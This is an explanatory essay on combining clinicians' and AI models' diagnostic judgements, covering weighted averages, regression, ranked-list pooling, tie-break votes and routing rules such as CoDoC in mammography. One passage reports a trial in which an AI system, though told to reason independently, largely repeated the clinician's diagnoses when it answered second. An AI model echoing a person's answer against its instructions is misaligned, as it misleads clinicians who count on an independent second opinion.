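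An average of two probabilities can't be higher than both, even when both sources have evidence that raises the probability. If 5% of patients have a disease and two sources with separate evidence each put a patient's probability at 20%, the correct combined probability is about 54%, but every average is 20%. Real clinicians and models share much of their evidence, so the right weights usually lie between those for an average and those for fully separate evidence, which is why they need to be fitted.

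A regression also corrects habitual errors. An equal average would keep half of the overestimate made by the Basel physicians who greatly overestimated the risk of death, whereas a regression fitted to their past estimates would scale it down. Granger and Ramanathan came to a similar view about economic forecasts in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, where the method that worked best for hog prices added a constant and did not require the weights to add up to one.

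### When mixing beats the better source

Averaging always improves on the worse source or matches it, but a hospital could get more than that by following whichever source is better. Suppose both estimates are unbiased, so that neither is too high or too low on average. Let the better source's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the worse source's a standard deviation of *r*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors. The variance of the equal average's error is

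(1 + *r*² + 2*ρr*) / 4

The better source alone has a variance of 1, so the equal average beats it only if

*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3

With uncorrelated errors, *r* must be below 1.73. With a correlation of 0.5, it must be below 1.30.

Unequal weights allow a wider gap. Bates and Granger (1969), who worked on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, set the weights from each forecast's past errors. In the same notation, the best weight on the worse source is

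*v* = (1 − *ρr*) / (1 + *r*² − 2*ρr*)

The table gives the error of each mix as a multiple of the better source's error, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

| *r* | *ρ* | Error of equal average | Best weight on worse source | Error of best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
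| 2 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row the worse source is useless, which happens whenever *ρ* equals 1/*r*. At higher correlations its best weight is negative. This is mathematically correct, but if the doctor is the worse source, it means lowering a patient's estimated risk because the doctor is worried, which hospitals would probably be reluctant to do.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reprints Bates and Granger's original figures. The two airline forecasts had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equally weighted average had an average squared error of 150. This implies that the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of about 0.56. If the errors had been uncorrelated, combining the forecasts would have reduced the average squared error to about 96.

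Suppose a model's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and a clinician's by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. An equal average of the two is typically off by 10.2 points, slightly more than the model alone. The best mix gives the clinician a weight of 0.23 and is off by 9.3 points. The mix beats the model alone whenever the clinician's weight is above zero and below twice the best value, and the equal average's weight of 0.5 is just above that range.

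Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, but a hospital can check the same condition with Brier scores:

Brier score of the equal average = mean of the two Brier scores − ¼ × (mean squared difference between *h* and *m*)

The equal average of the clinician's and the model's probabilities has a better Brier score than either alone if the mean squared difference between those probabilities is more than twice the gap between the two Brier scores. For the four invented patients in the earlier data table, the clinician scores 0.376, the model 0.334 and the equal average 0.325. That small improvement doesn't change how many of the four get the right decision.

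Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of pooling judgements. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among simulated committees of these people were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. These committees included only people, and we can hope that people and models make less similar errors.

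### Tests with patients' outcomes

The classic medical test is SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill adults in hospital. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus and colleagues, 1995) describes a model that estimated survival over 180 days from data including neurologic function, whether the patient had cancer, and 11 physiological measurements taken on the third day. Physicians gave their own estimates on the same day. In a second group of patients, not used to build the model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.78 for the model and about the same for the physicians. Combining the model's estimates with the physicians' raised the area to 0.82 and identified more patients with a very high chance of survival or death.

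Combining the two judgements also helped in intensive care, although the physicians were better than the models. *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* reports areas under the curve of 0.78 to 0.79 for physicians' predictions of death, 0.71 to 0.74 for models without those predictions, and 0.80 to 0.83 for models that included them. The combined models also had the best Brier scores, at 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for the physicians. A hospital that used only the more accurate source would have discarded the models and lost this improvement.

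Wu and Wang (2026), in *Information rather than architecture*, tested this combination on 879 women referred for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Of these women, 242 had cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Before the biopsy results came back, a clinician recorded a positive or negative judgement. That judgement alone had an area under the curve of 0.671. A regression on routine data such as age, smear results and HPV tests reached about 0.689, and adding the clinician's judgement raised this to 0.757. Wu and Wang also tried nine other kinds of model, including large neural networks, and none significantly improved on the regression. All ten models performed worse without the clinician's judgement.

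Some of this gain may be artificial, because the pathologists who made the reference diagnosis could read the clinician's provisional diagnosis on the request form. The effect on decisions was also smaller than the curves suggest. Wu and Wang found that the combined regression had a similar net benefit to a stepwise rule, which refers every woman the clinician judges positive and uses the model to decide whether to refer the others. At a threshold of 10%, the stepwise rule was much better than the clinician alone but barely better than referring everyone. At 30%, its advantage over the clinician was too small to detect.

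### Pooling confidence and lists of diagnoses

In a more elaborate formula, the weight varies with confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, combined human and machine answers about distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects. According to OpenGov Asia, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifier produced a continuous score. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, or than combining two people or two algorithms. Steyvers and colleagues showed that the human and the machine need not be equally accurate for the combination to help, as long as the difference in accuracy stays within a limit that depends on how correlated they are.

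This work is now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are old and the task wasn't medical, but the requirements still apply. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), higher confidence must go with higher accuracy, and the two sources must make different errors. If a clinician is equally sure of every judgement, a formula can't use that confidence to distinguish the more reliable judgements from the less reliable ones.

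Diagnosis often means choosing among thousands of diseases, and there may be no probabilities to average. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined ranked lists of diagnoses instead. They used 40,762 lists that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases, and top-five lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis earned points from each list it appeared on, equal to the weight given to that physician or model divided by the diagnosis's rank on the list. The diagnosis with the highest total came first.

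Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All weights started at 1. After each training case, the weight of any physician or model that was right increased by the share of the group that was wrong, so a correct answer added the most when most others were wrong. Because many physicians had answered only a few cases, all physicians shared one weight, while each model had its own.

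In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, only the model was right for 120 and only the clinician for 70. This procedure would give the model a weight of 61 and the clinician a weight of 36, or about 1.7 to 1. Suppose the model lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, and the clinician lists pulmonary embolism and then pericarditis. Pneumonia gets 1.7 points. Pulmonary embolism gets 1 from the clinician and 0.85 from the model, so it comes first with 1.85. If the model had not listed pulmonary embolism, the clinician's first choice would have come second, behind pneumonia.

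Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong disease, so combining their answers tended to add support to the correct diagnosis rather than to any one wrong disease. Two language models made the same mistakes more often than a physician and a model did.

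This is strong evidence that physicians' answers contained information the models of that time lacked. The size of the benefit in a clinic is much less certain. An editorial panel had selected the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements they measured as an upper limit. The best model also gained the least from adding physicians, and current models are much better than all five, so the benefit may now be smaller.

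Another approach is to give the physicians' answers to the model and let it produce the combined list. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a test of this by Lam and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The test used five models and 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Pooled lists from several resident physicians consistently made the models more accurate, while a single physician's list sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes less.

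A model that sees a physician's answer may repeat it. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which an AI system gave its opinion either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the system answered second and 3% when it answered first, although it had been told to reason independently. A fixed formula can combine the two answers after each has been reached independently.

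Newer reports often make it unclear how much pooling contributes to accuracy. *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) describes a Spanish study of real paediatric cases. Accuracy was highest, at 94.3%, when AI tools had extended clinical information and worked alongside human experts. The extra information may account for part of that figure.

### Yes-or-no answers

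Hospitals usually record decisions rather than probabilities, and averaging decisions loses most of the benefit of combining the two judgements. If one clinician and one model each give a yes-or-no answer, a weighted vote always matches the answer with the larger weight, so it is the same as following the model or ignoring it. If the weights are equal, the vote is tied whenever the two disagree.

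A regression can still use a yes-or-no judgement if the model gives a probability. In Wu and Wang's data, a clinician's positive judgement multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.3, and a negative one multiplies them by about 0.56. If the clinician's evidence were independent of the model's, a service with a 20% threshold should refer women the clinician judges positive when the model's probability is above about 6%, and those judged negative when it is above about 31%. In practice the evidence overlaps, so the right cut-offs are probably closer together.

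Another remedy is to ask a second person when a clinician and an AI system, answering independently, disagree. The second person hasn't seen the AI's answer, and the final decision is always the majority vote of the three. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) replayed this rule on ten data sets, four of them medical, and compared it with showing people the AI's answer as advice. The vote was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

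When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it 34% of the time. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's errors less often, 47% of the time compared with 80% for people who received advice. The vote was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

Applying those rates to the 1,000 invented patients gives about 827 correct decisions with advice and 848 with the vote, while following the model gives 850. The vote therefore does better than advice but no better than the model alone, and its extra readings would be worthwhile only with more accurate tie-breakers. A tie-breaker who was right in three-quarters of the 190 disagreements would bring the total to about 872, so a hospital should probably give this job to its most accurate clinicians.

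### Weights from another hospital

Weights fitted in one hospital may be wrong for another, where the clinicians, patients and records differ. Wu and Wang tested their regression on 103 women from two other institutions. Including the clinician's judgement raised the area under the curve by 0.028, compared with 0.069 in the original hospital. Only 34 of these women had the disease, which is too few to distinguish a smaller gain from no gain.

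Even within one hospital, fitting weights takes data. Economists have often found that equal averages beat fitted weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation is error in estimating the weights. In the example with errors of 10 and 15 points, if patients' risks are around 20%, we can expect a fitted weight to beat the equal average only with data from roughly 100 past patients, and to beat the model alone only with about 130.

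The weights don't have to be very precise, because a mix is more accurate than the model alone as long as the clinician's weight is less than twice its best value. Suppose one hospital fits a weight of 0.23 and a second adopts it, but the second hospital's clinicians are typically off by 20 points instead of 15. The second hospital's mix would typically be off by 10.1 points, almost the same as the model's 10, while an equal average would be off by 12.4. Using half of the best weight still gives three-quarters of the possible reduction in squared error. A hospital that is unsure how accurate its clinicians are should therefore give the less accurate source too little weight rather than too much.

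Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when the two sources are about equally accurate. In the cases Zöller and colleagues studied, fitted weights usually did better, but equally weighted groups of physicians and models generally outperformed individual physicians and models.

### A much stronger model

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a very good model leaves little for the clinician to add. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* compares three models with physicians worldwide on 272 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Claude 3.7, already an old model, was right in 89.0% of cases, and the physicians' majority vote was right in 46.7%. Claude missed about 30 cases, so even a perfect way of combining the two could have added no more than that to its 242 correct answers. The physicians' vote was wrong in about 145 cases, and Claude was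 right in at least 115 of those, so a formula that gave the physicians much weight would probably have been less accurate than Claude alone.

The quiz probably exaggerates the gap. The journal publishes the answers, so the models may have been trained on some of the cases, and readers vote quickly instead of making a considered diagnosis. The physicians also had the same picture and text as the models, whereas a clinician who examines the patient has separate evidence, which should make the clinician's errors less correlated with the model's. If the errors were completely uncorrelated and the clinician's were three times as large, the best mix would still have about 5% less error than the model alone. At a correlation of one third, the clinician's estimate would add nothing.

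## The case for dividing patients between the model and the clinician

A model that is much more accurate than clinicians overall may still be less accurate than they are for certain patients. A mix with one fixed weight makes little use of this, because the clinician's judgement gets the same small weight for every patient. Routing lets the clinician alone decide for those patients and leaves the rest to the model. It also saves clinicians' time, because a mix needs both judgements for everyone.

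### The ideal rule

Let *x* stand for everything the router can take into account about a patient, such as the scan and the patient's age. The most accurate rule is to send the patient to the clinician if

P(clinician right | *x*) > P(model right | *x*)

and to use the model's output otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this for the case where all errors are equally bad. If the clinician's time has a price, the clinician's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least that price. If missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the rule has to compare expected harms.

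The rule needs two estimates for each patient, and the model's confidence is only one of them. Suppose that the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, for whom the model is right 850 times and the clinician 800 times, are of three kinds:

| Kind of patient | Number | Model right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 600 | 582 (97%) | 540 (90%) |
| Faint, early changes | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
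| Scars from earlier surgery | 200 | 148 (74%) | 170 (85%) |

If the model's confidence is well calibrated, it is lowest for patients with faint changes. But the clinician is less accurate than the model on these patients, and does better only on patients with scars.

| Patients sent to the clinician | Patients right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 850 |
| Everyone | 800 |
| 200 chosen at random | 840 |
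| Faint changes (lowest confidence) | 820 |
| Faint changes and scars | 842 |
| Scars only (the ideal rule) | 872 |

Sending the clinician the 200 cases the model is least certain about is worse here than sending 200 at random. Using a fixed confidence cut-off comes from rejection learning, a field that dates from 1970. It assumes that the penalty for handing over a case is always the same, which means assuming that the clinician is equally accurate for every kind of patient. A hospital that knew only the clinician's average accuracy of 80% would hand over every case where the model's confidence was below 80%. It would expect 902 correct decisions but get 842.

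Even the ideal rule falls well short of the perfect arbiter's 920. The router assigns each patient to the model or the clinician before anyone knows which of the two is right, so it can only rely on which is usually right for patients of that kind.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that, in grading liver fibrosis from CT scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Dividing the patients between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

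### Routing as a way to spend doctors' time

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated routing as a problem of allocating a limited number of readings by doctors. Let *g*(*x*) be the model's expected error on patient *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *k*) be the expected error when *k* doctors look at that patient. The aim is to make

(sum of *g*(*x*) over patients left to the model) + (sum of *f*(*x*, *k*) over the other patients)

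as small as possible without exceeding the total number of readings. A simple way to do this is to rank patients by *f* − *g* and give the model those for whom the difference is largest.

One test of dividing patients between an algorithm and doctors used photographs of the retina to judge whether patients with diabetes had eye damage that needed a specialist. The reference answer was a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced this to about 3.5%.

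Some of that improvement comes from having more doctors read each photograph the algorithm leaves to them. If a clinic has enough doctors for one reading per photograph and the algorithm takes 60% of the photographs, each remaining photograph can have 2.5 readings on average. The fall from 4% to 3.5% therefore overstates what a clinic would gain if it used routing to reduce its doctors' workload instead of reallocating it.

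Raghu and colleagues estimated *f* and *g* by training two small neural networks, one to predict whether doctors would disagree about a photograph and the other to predict whether the algorithm would be wrong. Ranking the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, but by less. Low confidence was therefore a usable guide here, unlike in the invented example. Ranking by the true error rates, which no clinic would know in advance, did much better than either method. The doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on only about 5% of the photographs, and the networks identified those photographs only roughly.

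The networks were better at finding easy cases. They picked out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. A clinic that regards an algorithm's mistake as far worse than a doctor's might still automate a group like that.

### Training the model and the router together

Mozannar and Sontag went further and trained the model and the router as one system. Their network has an output for each possible diagnosis and one more for "send to the clinician". For each training patient, the training procedure tries to minimise

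−log *p*(correct diagnosis) − *c* × log *p*(send to the clinician)

where *p* is the share that the network gives to an output, and *c* is 1 if the clinician was right about that patient and 0 if not. The network therefore learns to put weight on the extra output for the kinds of patient that clinicians get right.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, each share becomes proportional to the corresponding chance of being right, so choosing the largest share is the same as applying the ideal rule. For a patient with scars, the two possible diagnoses have chances of 74% and 26%, and the clinician's chance of being right is 85%. These add up to 185%, so the shares are 40%, 14% and 46%, and the patient goes to the clinician. For a patient with faint changes, the chances are 60%, 40% and 45%. The shares are 41%, 28% and 31%, so the model's diagnosis stands.

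Joint training also allows a simple model to specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy patients, in a population with two groups that need different lines. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise that suits neither group. Joint training lets the router send one group to a clinician who judges that group well, so the model can fit its line to the other. They expect this to help most when data are scarce or the model is simple, which suggests that large modern models have less to gain. Their medical experiment used chest X-rays and simulated experts, so it provides little evidence of how real radiologists would perform.

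Later methods can choose among several experts, according to the history of the field in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). A hospital could in principle send a patient to the radiologist who is best at that kind of scan.

### What the router has to learn from

All of these methods need clinicians' judgements on the training cases, in addition to the scans and the reference answers. Raghu and colleagues had grades from one to three doctors for most training photographs and many more grades for each test photograph. Mozannar and Sontag's method requires at least one expert decision per case. Many public data sets include reference answers but no clinicians' judgements, so researchers cannot train a router on them.

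Hospital records usually contain decisions from only one clinician per patient, and patients are not randomly assigned to clinicians. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, dealt with the same problem in records from a child-abuse hotline. They trained a model to predict the staff's decisions, then checked whether each prediction depended on the past decisions of many staff members or only a few. When it depended on many and the model was confident, they inferred that the staff would agree with one another.

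This can show where experts are consistent, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be consistently wrong. Records also lack results for tests that nobody ordered. If clinicians never order a biopsy for a certain kind of patient, the records can't show whether they are right not to.

### Replays in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested decision referral, the routing rule that Eisemann and colleagues later studied in live screening. Using 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German sites, they set the cut-offs for confidently normal and highly suspicious scans on one part of the data, and used radiologists' recorded decisions for the scans in between. They compared this rule with the model alone and with a single radiologist, both on new women from six of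 the sites and on women from two sites not used in training.

At the two new sites, the model alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists, but routing had higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists and classified 63% of the examinations as normal without one. A service could choose other cut-offs. One pair automated 73.8% of examinations and raised specificity by 2.5 percentage points with almost no change in sensitivity, while another raised sensitivity by 4.6 points and lowered specificity by 0.8.

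Leibig and colleagues assumed in their replay that radiologists would accept every automated decision and would read the remaining scans as they had before. They argue that human oversight could only improve on the model's mistakes, but concede that a radiologist might reject a correct warning. The data left out cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds, so the replay can't show how often the model would have found, or confidently dismissed, a cancer that both original readers missed. Vara, which develops the tool, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

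*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a router from Google that works with a model nobody is allowed to alter. Hospitals that buy a commercial tool are usually in this position. CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the reference answer for each past patient.

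For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician and the model would be right, separately for patients with and without the disease. The hospital chooses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, and CoDoC sends a score to the clinician if doing so raises

*λ* × sensitivity + (1 − *λ*) × specificity

Suppose that 5% of women with cancer and 3% of healthy women have scores just below the model's recall threshold, so the model would recall none of them. If readers would recall 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones, sending them all to readers raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.3 points. The model would recall every woman just above the threshold, so sending those women to readers can raise specificity by removing false alarms but can lower sensitivity by missing cancers. Sending both groups to readers can therefore improve sensitivity and specificity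 together.

When there are few past patients, estimates for individual scores are erratic, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. CoDoC gave almost the same results on large data sets as Leibig and colleagues' method, which searches for the best cut-offs, but did better on a US data set with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent. CoDoC's figures are for settings that aimed to raise specificity without losing sensitivity.

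| Replay | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, two new German sites, one reader | 87.2 / 93.4 | 84.6 / 91.3 | 89.8 / 94.3 |
| CoDoC, UK, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| CoDoC, UK, two readers with arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| CoDoC, US, one reader and a different model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

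The UK sensitivities are lower partly because that test counted cancers found over 39 months. It covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. With two readers and arbitration, routing cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and removed about a fifth of the false alarms, based on the rounded specificities, or a quarter according to the abstract.

The US result looks the most impressive, but it is based on about 30 cancers, of which the readers and CoDoC would each have found 29. Dvijotham and colleagues counted sensitivity as no worse if it fell by 5 percentage points or less. That is a wide margin for cancer screening, although the losses in this table are much smaller.

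CoDoC's developers, like Leibig and colleagues, assumed that clinicians read each case independently of the model and in the same way as before. CoDoC also uses only the model's score to divide patients, so it sends two women with the same score either both to the model or both to the clinician, even if one has a scar that a radiologist would recognise at once.

### When no confidence-based rule can help

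Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. The task was to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Three radiologists and five companies' models had read the X-rays, and all five models were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved the specificity of three of the models by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, sending about a quarter to a third of the X-rays to radiologists. It did not significantly improve the two best models.

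To find out whether a better router could have helped those two, they let CoDoC send radiologists the X-rays whose scores fell within up to ten separate ranges, and they tuned it on the same X-rays they used to test it. Both choices favored CoDoC, but it was still barely more accurate than the models alone. More data or finer tuning would therefore not have much improved a rule based on the model's score.

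A hospital can run this check on its own records before it pays for a router. A failure would show that the model's confidence alone is not enough to divide patients well, though a router that also uses the patient's history or the image itself might still work. Routing also gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer patients for whom the clinician is the better judge, and the router has to identify them more precisely.

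### Five pathways on one set of women

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria compared routing with other ways of using a mammography model on the same 149,105 screening examinations. They counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and set the model's thresholds using data from a separate group of women. In the current pathway, there are two readers, and a third settles disagreements.

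| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| Model alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| Model replaces one of the two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Model decides confident cases; readers decide the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| Model decides whether a woman gets one reader or two | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

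In the fifth pathway, a single reader used the model as an aid. This was less accurate than the current pathway, even when the researchers assumed that the reader used the model well. Routing the confident cases to the model found 25 more cancers than the current pathway, with 779 fewer needless recalls. Replacing a reader with the model found 33 more cancers. Routing therefore isn't clearly more accurate than replacing a reader, but it saves far more of the readers' time.

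These figures assume that readers can't see the model's output, except that the arbitrator sees the first two opinions. The researchers then modelled what might happen if readers could see it and switched to the model's answer in up to half of disagreements. They tested three versions, in which readers switched only when the model was right, only when it was wrong, or in either case. In the pathway where the model chooses between one reader and two, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, sensitivity ranged from about 73% to 83%. The routing pathway became more accurate in the first version and much less sensitive in the second. In the third, its accuracy moved closer to that of the model alone.

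The simulated results are limits rather than forecasts, because nobody measured how readers react to the model's output. Real readers would presumably accept some of the model's good answers and some of its bad ones. The simulation still gives a reason to hide the model's output from readers when a case is routed to them.

### New clinicians, fairness and the number of cases

A router learns from particular clinicians and may not suit others. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to UK readers whose opinions had not been used to tune it, sensitivity or specificity improved for every reader, by 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points on average. This is reassuring, though the readers all worked in the same national programme.

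Some newer methods adapt to each person. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, group people by the mistakes they tend to make and train a separate model for each group. A new user labels a few cases with known answers, and the system matches that person to the nearest group. The matched model then combines the user's label with its own reading of each case. This is closer to mixing than to routing, but a router could use the same matching step. The system rejects any user who is more accurate than its basic model on those first cases. That seems too strict for medicine, because a less accurate model can still correct some of a good clinician's mistakes.

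Fairness is a harder problem, because the ideal rule may treat groups of patients differently. In Grote and Keeling's example of knee pain, the most accurate division was by race, which they found unacceptable. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train a separate model for each patient group, along with a gate that sets how much weight each model and the clinician get. The gate uses only the image, so a hospital doesn't need to record a patient's race or sex to use it. Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than methods that address these separately.

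A gate's decisions can still vary with race even if race is not one of its inputs. CoDoC had no information about age, but it sent more women over 70 to readers because the model's scores for them more often fell in the uncertain range. This was useful because the model was worse than readers for this group, but a hospital should still check which groups get the model's decision and which get a clinician's.

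The number of patients to hand over depends on how many correct decisions each extra reading adds. In the invented example, sending the 200 patients with scars to the clinician adds 22 correct decisions, or about one for every nine readings. A better router can also get the same accuracy from fewer readings. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave their router an estimate of how uncertain each diagnosis was. For fluid around the lungs, the router matched an earlier method's F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are right) while handing over 36% of patients instead of 69%.

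In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had people and a system share the task of assigning 20 patients to appointments that the patients were likely to attend. The system made the assignments it was most confident about and left between 5 and 20 patients to a person. An algorithm tried different numbers and increasingly used those that gave the best results. The combined assignments were better than those made by the people or the system alone.

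The 800 participants were online volunteers, not clinicians, the hospital was fictional, and the researchers deliberately gave participants more accurate information than the system had. But participants had two minutes per task however many patients they received, so the method could account for how well they coped with a longer list. Most replays can't do this, because they reuse judgements that clinicians made under their old workload.

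### Moving cut-offs, harder lists and unseen errors

A cut-off that works in one hospital may be wrong in another. Leibig and colleagues chose a threshold at which the model alone matched the radiologists' sensitivity, but on new women from the same sites, its sensitivity was 1.5 percentage points below theirs. The gains from dividing patients between the model and the radiologists held up better. Sensitivity rose by 4.0 points for those women and 2.6 points at the new sites, and specificity also rose in both. This is somewhat expected, because at an ideal cut-off the clinician and the model are equally likely to be right, so it hardly matters which of them judges the few patients near it.

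A large shift is more dangerous. During the Aberdeen study, de Vries and colleagues halted changes to the mammography machines because earlier work had suggested that such changes could affect the model, but a hospital can't put them off forever. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested their first mammography model on a new US population, the model alone performed clearly worse. CoDoC still improved on both the model and the readers there, but only after they had tuned it on local patients. A hospital should expect to repeat this tuning after any major change.

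Clinicians may also read scans differently when the model has removed some of them. If the model removes only normal scans, cancer becomes more common among the rest. For example, if 1% of women have cancer and the model clears 63% of scans, including 3% of the cancers, the proportion with cancer among the remaining scans rises to about 2.6%. Readers who see cancer more often may recall women more readily. Leibig and colleagues' rule also removes the most suspicious scans, which they say keeps the proportion close to the original. Even so, readers may judge scans differently if they know the model could not classify any of them confidently, and a day without easy cases may be more tiring. Neither the Aberdeen nor the Victorian simulation allowed for such changes.

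How much this matters depends on the difference in accuracy between the clinician and the model. In the invented example, the clinician's accuracy for patients with scars would have to fall from 85% to below 74% before routing did worse than following the model. The clinician's accuracy could also rise, since a clinician with fewer cases has more time for each.

Errors in the automated cases are the most troubling problem, because no clinician sees them. With the figures above, the model would wrongly clear about one woman with cancer in every 2,100 automated scans. Staff rereading a random sample would need thousands of readings to find a handful of these cancers, so a screening service would have to rely mainly on later diagnoses, which can take years to appear. A second radiologist still reads every scan in Leibig and colleagues' design, but in the CoDoC workflow with 0.7 readings per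 woman, about two-thirds of women would have no human reader.

When a certain kind of case is automated, the router also stops getting data on how clinicians judge it, so nobody can tell whether they have become better than the model at it. A hospital can avoid this by having clinicians judge a small random share of the automated cases without seeing the model's output. Those readings would catch few of the cancers the model misses, but they would keep the comparison between clinicians and the model up to date.

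## Whether one must first know which of the two is more accurate

A hospital doesn't need to know whether the model or the clinician is more accurate before it chooses a strategy. It may seem necessary because following the model looks right if the model is more accurate, ignoring it if it is less accurate, and averaging if the two are about equal. But the hospital can score every strategy on the same patients and adopt the best one. It can also use these results to find out which is more accurate, by counting how often the unaided judgement and the model's output match the reference answer.

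### Yielding to a superior

Philosophers who write about disagreement often start from the relative standing of the two parties. On a common view, a person should yield to a superior, move about halfway toward a peer's opinion, and hardly move toward an inferior's.

Lange sets out the "track-record argument" for yielding, which comes from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Suppose a system reliably outperforms a clinician at reading a certain kind of scan, and she wants to be right as often as possible. If she weighs her own reasons against the output, she will sometimes reach a different answer. Because the system is right more often than she is, these departures will tend to make her less accurate. She should therefore replace her own reasons with the output rather than balance the two.

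This closely resembles Bishop and Trout's warning against selective defection and has the same weakness. A system that is more accurate over all patients may not be more accurate for the patients on whom the clinician departs from it. The claim about half-measures is also too strong, because the average of two estimates can have a smaller error than the better estimate alone.

Lange's own three objections are different. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already taken their reasons into account, even when it hasn't. An AI system often fails without the hesitation or self-contradiction that a failing human expert may show. A doctor who gives up her own reasons and accepts an unexplained output no longer has any reasons for the diagnosis. The first objection bears directly on accuracy, and a hospital can check it by counting the cases in which only the clinician was right.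 The other two are mainly about whether anyone would notice if the system got worse.

His total evidence view still starts from which of the two is more accurate, since the user defers by default to a system with a demonstrated advantage, except on the four grounds described earlier. Two of those grounds, a question outside the validated domain and signs of bias, are reasons to think that the system is less accurate for this patient than it usually is. Evidence that the system did not use lets a clinician decide against it even if the clinician is less accurate overall, as in the case of the broken leg.

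One ground for not deferring to the system is that a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. A clinician who is about as accurate as the system seems to count as such an authority herself. The rule would then have her withhold deference whenever she disagrees with the system, but it would not specify what she should decide instead.

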